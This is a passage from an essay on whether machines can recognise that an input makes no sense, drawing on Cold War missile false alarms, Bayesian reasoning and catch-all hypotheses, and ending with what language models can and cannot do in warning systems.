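| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Even |
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 100,000 to 1 against an attack |

The same report of five missiles leads to opposite conclusions in different rows, although every row uses the same assumptions about how wars start. If the designers leave out the possibility of a false alarm, the denominator is zero and the system must conclude that there is an attack, however absurd the report.

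A careful engineer could make the ordinary mistake of treating five false launch reports as independent. If each has a probability of 1 in 250, multiplying the probabilities gives (1/250)⁵, or about one in a trillion. The multiplication is wrong because one low sun behind several clouds can produce all five reports.

No test could have justified such confidence either. To be 95% sure that the nightly failure rate is below p, an operator needs about 3/p nights without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100 million, the break-even point in the table, that is 300 million nights, or more than 800,000 years. A year without a false alarm would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 120.

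Petrov's knowledge of strategy mattered less in this calculation than his distrust of the equipment. If the satellites had reported the full barrage he expected, and the probability of such a false alarm had also been 1 in 1,000, the odds would still have been about 100 to 1 against an attack, because attacks are so rare. Seeing only five missiles multiplies those odds by a thousand, whereas moving from the top row of the table to the bottom changes them by a factor of a billion.

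Political tension also affects the result. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and someone might have put the probability of an attack at 1 in 100. With a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds would then have been 100 to 1 against.

### An argument that no machine has the notion

These cases suggest a general argument, which extends Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines:

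1. A system can judge an input only by its own model of the world.
2. The most harmful nonsense arises where that model is wrong or the channel that supplies its data is faulty.
3. A model cannot report an error that it has no means to represent.
4. Nobody can list all such errors in advance.

Therefore no machine has a general ability to recognise that something does not make sense.

Each premise is plausible, and each has a weakness.

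### Where harmful nonsense comes from

Several of the worst cases do fit the claim about faulty models and channels. At Thule, the model of what could rise over the horizon was wrong. In June 1980 the fault was in a channel. NORAD constantly sent other American command centres a message with the number of missiles detected, normally zero, partly to check that the circuits worked. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a failed 46-cent chip replaced some zeros with 2s. The warning sensors had detected nothing, but displays showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

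Such a list has a selection effect, though, because designers have usually dealt with the errors that a system's model can represent, so the accidents that investigators study will mostly involve the rest. A better detector would also not have prevented some serious failures, in which the system recognised the problem but responded badly. In the British air traffic failure of 2023, the program detected that its result was impossible, and its response caused the harm. Similarly, when a language model writes that a number is missing and then invents one, its answer is wrong despite an adequate model of the problem.

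### Evidence from outside the model

Designers can give a system a second source of evidence that does not share the assumptions of the first. American commanders called off further action in June 1980 because the satellites and radars showed no launches. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues explain that this satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so at least one of the two views would be free of reflections at any moment. The backup could provide evidence against a false launch report even though the system had no concept of a cloud.

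A defender of the argument can answer that two satellites and a rule for comparing them form a larger system, whose model includes the assumption that the satellites will not fail together. Suppose each gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will do so on 1 night in a million. But if something causes false alarms from both on 1 night in 10,000, it will produce about a hundred times as many joint false alarms as coincidence.

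Shared causes can be hard to see. Chatham House reports that Petrov checked readings from other satellites in the same system, and that they matched the false warning. According to Woods, an aviation study by Rayo and colleagues found that a complicated set of automatic systems can hide connections that turn an intended backup into a single point of failure.

This answer defends the premise, but if "its own model" includes every sensor, monitor and outside source that a system can consult, the premise is true without implying that the system is trapped. Adding an independent source reduces the errors that can pass unnoticed, even if never to zero.

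### Allowing for an unknown explanation

A system can also represent the possibility of an error without representing the error itself. Philosophers of science call this the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the explanations a system can represent is true. If the system has explanations H₁, H₂ and so on, and C is the catch-all, Bayes' rule gives the probability of C after some data x as

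P(C | x) = P(C) p(x | C) / [P(C) p(x | C) + P(H₁) p(x | H₁) + P(H₂) p(x | H₂) + … ].

Without C, the probabilities of the listed explanations add up to 1 whatever the data, just as a cat-or-dog classifier's two probabilities add up to 1 even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Adding C lets them all fall at once. But P(C) must start above zero, because updating on data multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

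It is hard to choose a value for p(x | C), the probability of the data if something unknown is going on. The hypothesis "an attack" predicts a barrage of missiles, but "something else" predicts nothing definite, so the designer has to make up a prediction. In another invented example, an attack again has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and only 1 attack in 1,000 would show a handful of missiles instead of a barrage. An unknown fault that produces a report has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

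| What the designer expects from unknown faults | If the report shows a handful | If the report shows a barrage |
|---|---|---|
| Handfuls and barrages equally often | Fault, 50,000 to 1 | Fault, 50 to 1 |
| A barrage in only 1 fault out of 1,000 | Fault, 100,000 to 1 | Attack, 10 to 1 |

The guess hardly affects the verdict for a handful of missiles, but it reverses the verdict for a barrage. A designer who had heard only of Petrov's alarm might choose the second row, but an American false alarm shows how badly that could turn out. In November 1979, software that simulated an attack somehow fed the live displays at NORAD, and a colleague told the president's national security adviser that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Petrov's rule about five missiles would not have cast doubt on that report. The first row has the opposite defect, because it would dismiss a genuine attack on this evidence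 alone.

The catch-all also gives little guidance about what to do. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. He could not say what the malfunction would be, so he could not propose a repair. He recommended continuing to rely on the people in the system.

### Checking a model without an alternative

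In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking how surprising the data are under the model itself, which requires no predictions from an unknown alternative. The check adds up the probabilities, under the whole model, of every result that is no more probable than the one observed. A very small total suggests that the model is wrong but doesn't show how it is wrong.

Suppose a satellite registers an average of two stray flashes on a quiet night and would register an average of about 500 in an attack, with both counts varying randomly (a Poisson distribution). One night it registers 12. The probability of exactly 12 is about one in a million on a quiet night and far smaller in an attack, so a system that only compares the two explanations will be practically certain that the night is quiet. If the probability of an attack is again 1 in 100,000, Box's total is about 1 in 88,000, which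 is a reason to suspect that neither explanation is right.

The premise about errors that a model cannot represent is therefore too strong. A model can reveal that something is wrong with it even without a description of the fault.

However, the check measures surprise, and surprising data can be correct. If a real attack produced 500 flashes, Box's total would be about 1 in 100,000, because the model assigns every attack a probability no higher than that. The check therefore barely distinguishes the genuine attack from the unexplained 12. It also misses faults whose results look ordinary. A broken satellite that reports two flashes every night would pass until someone checked how much the count varied from night to night. The premise still holds for errors that leave the data looking normal in every respect the model tests, since the model cannot detect them.

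### Broad knowledge instead of a list

Chatham House concludes from Petrov's case that programmers could include factors such as the number of missiles but could not foresee every outcome. The history of plausibility checks supports this. But this rules out a general detector only if the detector has to work from a list of foreseen cases. Petrov needed only a general belief about wars and some experience of the equipment to doubt the warning, not a rule about sunlit clouds.

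Large language models have acquired much general knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules. They can recognise that a lorry's cargo does not direct traffic, and the best ones now reject most of the nonsensical questions in a public test. The internal signal that Du and Hu found suggests that models have something like an abstract notion of a question not making sense, at least for impossible questions in maths and programming. But a model also has to use this knowledge when it decides how to respond, and one that doubts an invented term when asked whether it exists may still explain what it means.

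Petrov also knew things about his equipment that few texts would have revealed, such as that the computer had needed weeks of debugging and that its highest reliability rating was suspicious. A monitor with broad general knowledge but no record of the equipment's past faults would lack the evidence that most affected the calculation with Bayes' rule.

General beliefs can be wrong, too. Soviet leaders at the time feared a "decapitating" strike, a sudden attack meant to disable their command before they could respond. An officer with this in mind might have thought that an attack with a small number of missiles made sense.

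### Context and a stake in the outcome

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) draws a different distinction between people and machines, which he calls "Norbert's Contrast" after Wiener. He describes artificial agents as literal-minded and disconnected from the world, whereas human agents are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". Woods later developed his account of literal-minded machines in a book with Erik Hollnagel.

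Context explains why someone at NORAD might think to ask about Khrushchev's travels, which no radar manual would mention, and a stake in the outcome explains why they would make the effort. Having a stake also affects how someone acts when in doubt. Even at odds of 50/50, Petrov had to report something. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, his superiors would lose some minutes of warning before the radars detected it. If he wrongly confirmed a false one, he might bring a nuclear war closer. Weighing those two errors favours reporting a false alarm, even for someone undecided about whether the attack is real.

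Designers can write such costs into a program, as Chow's rule does. But the program then has only the costs that somebody thought to include, and nothing prompts it to look for evidence beyond its inputs. Woods describes literal-mindedness as the state machines start in and return to without continued effort from outside. On this view, engineers can make a system more sensitive to context, but they have to keep working at it as its surroundings change.

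People can also fail to notice that something doesn't make sense, even when they have context and a great deal at stake. Before the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, the fighter pilot following it reported that its lights were flashing, though a spy plane would have had reason to turn them off. The report alarmed no one on the ground, and all 269 people on board died.

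Podvig reconstructs a more detailed example, the false alarms of June 1980, in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first report, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although satellites and radars had detected no launches.

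NORAD soon declared that its sensors had detected nothing. At one point another display indicated that 220 missiles had already hit the United States, which people still working in the Pentagon had reason to doubt. According to a Senate report, staff at every command post were convinced by then that the data were wrong. Yet at 2:49 an officer called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later, the false readings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, and the crews started their engines again.

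Podvig blames the power of checklists. He suggests it might have helped if the officers' checklist had included the option "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this", which is a catch-all hypothesis. The officers evidently had this thought, but their procedures gave them no way to act on it.

Petrov may have been unusual. According to Sweeney, he told the BBC thirty years later that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the case shows what one experienced engineer could do, but it is poor evidence that people in general can recognise when something doesn't make sense. In the Moses illusion, people also often fail to notice that a question contradicts something they know.

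### Does the argument apply to people too?

The four premises seem just as true of people as of systems. People judge what they see and hear by their own beliefs, and their worst mistakes arise where those beliefs or their perceptions are wrong. They cannot name an error they have never conceived of, and nobody has a complete list of possible errors. It would follow that people have no general ability to recognise nonsense either.

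This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument to distinguish people from machines. If "general ability" means one that catches every error, the conclusion is correct, but it applies to every finite mind. If it means an imperfect ability that works across many subjects, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are also true of people, who have such an ability. Whether a machine has it, and how well it works, would then have to be tested.

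Someone who thinks machines lack this general notion could make the narrower claim that people can think of a new explanation after a surprise, whereas a system with a fixed set of hypotheses can only redistribute probability among them. Nobody had listed the moon as a possible source of missile warnings before it caused one on 5 October 1960, but people worked out the cause afterwards. Woods similarly puts a "huge premium on re-framing" when the world no longer matches a machine's model of it.

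This separates people from the original MCAS, the Thule radar and an ordinary image classifier, but less clearly from language models, which can propose explanations that no programmer listed. A warning system could query such a model for reasons a radar might be wrong, and the moon might well be among the answers. But someone would first have to design the system to make that query and to act on the answer before the supposed missiles were due to land.
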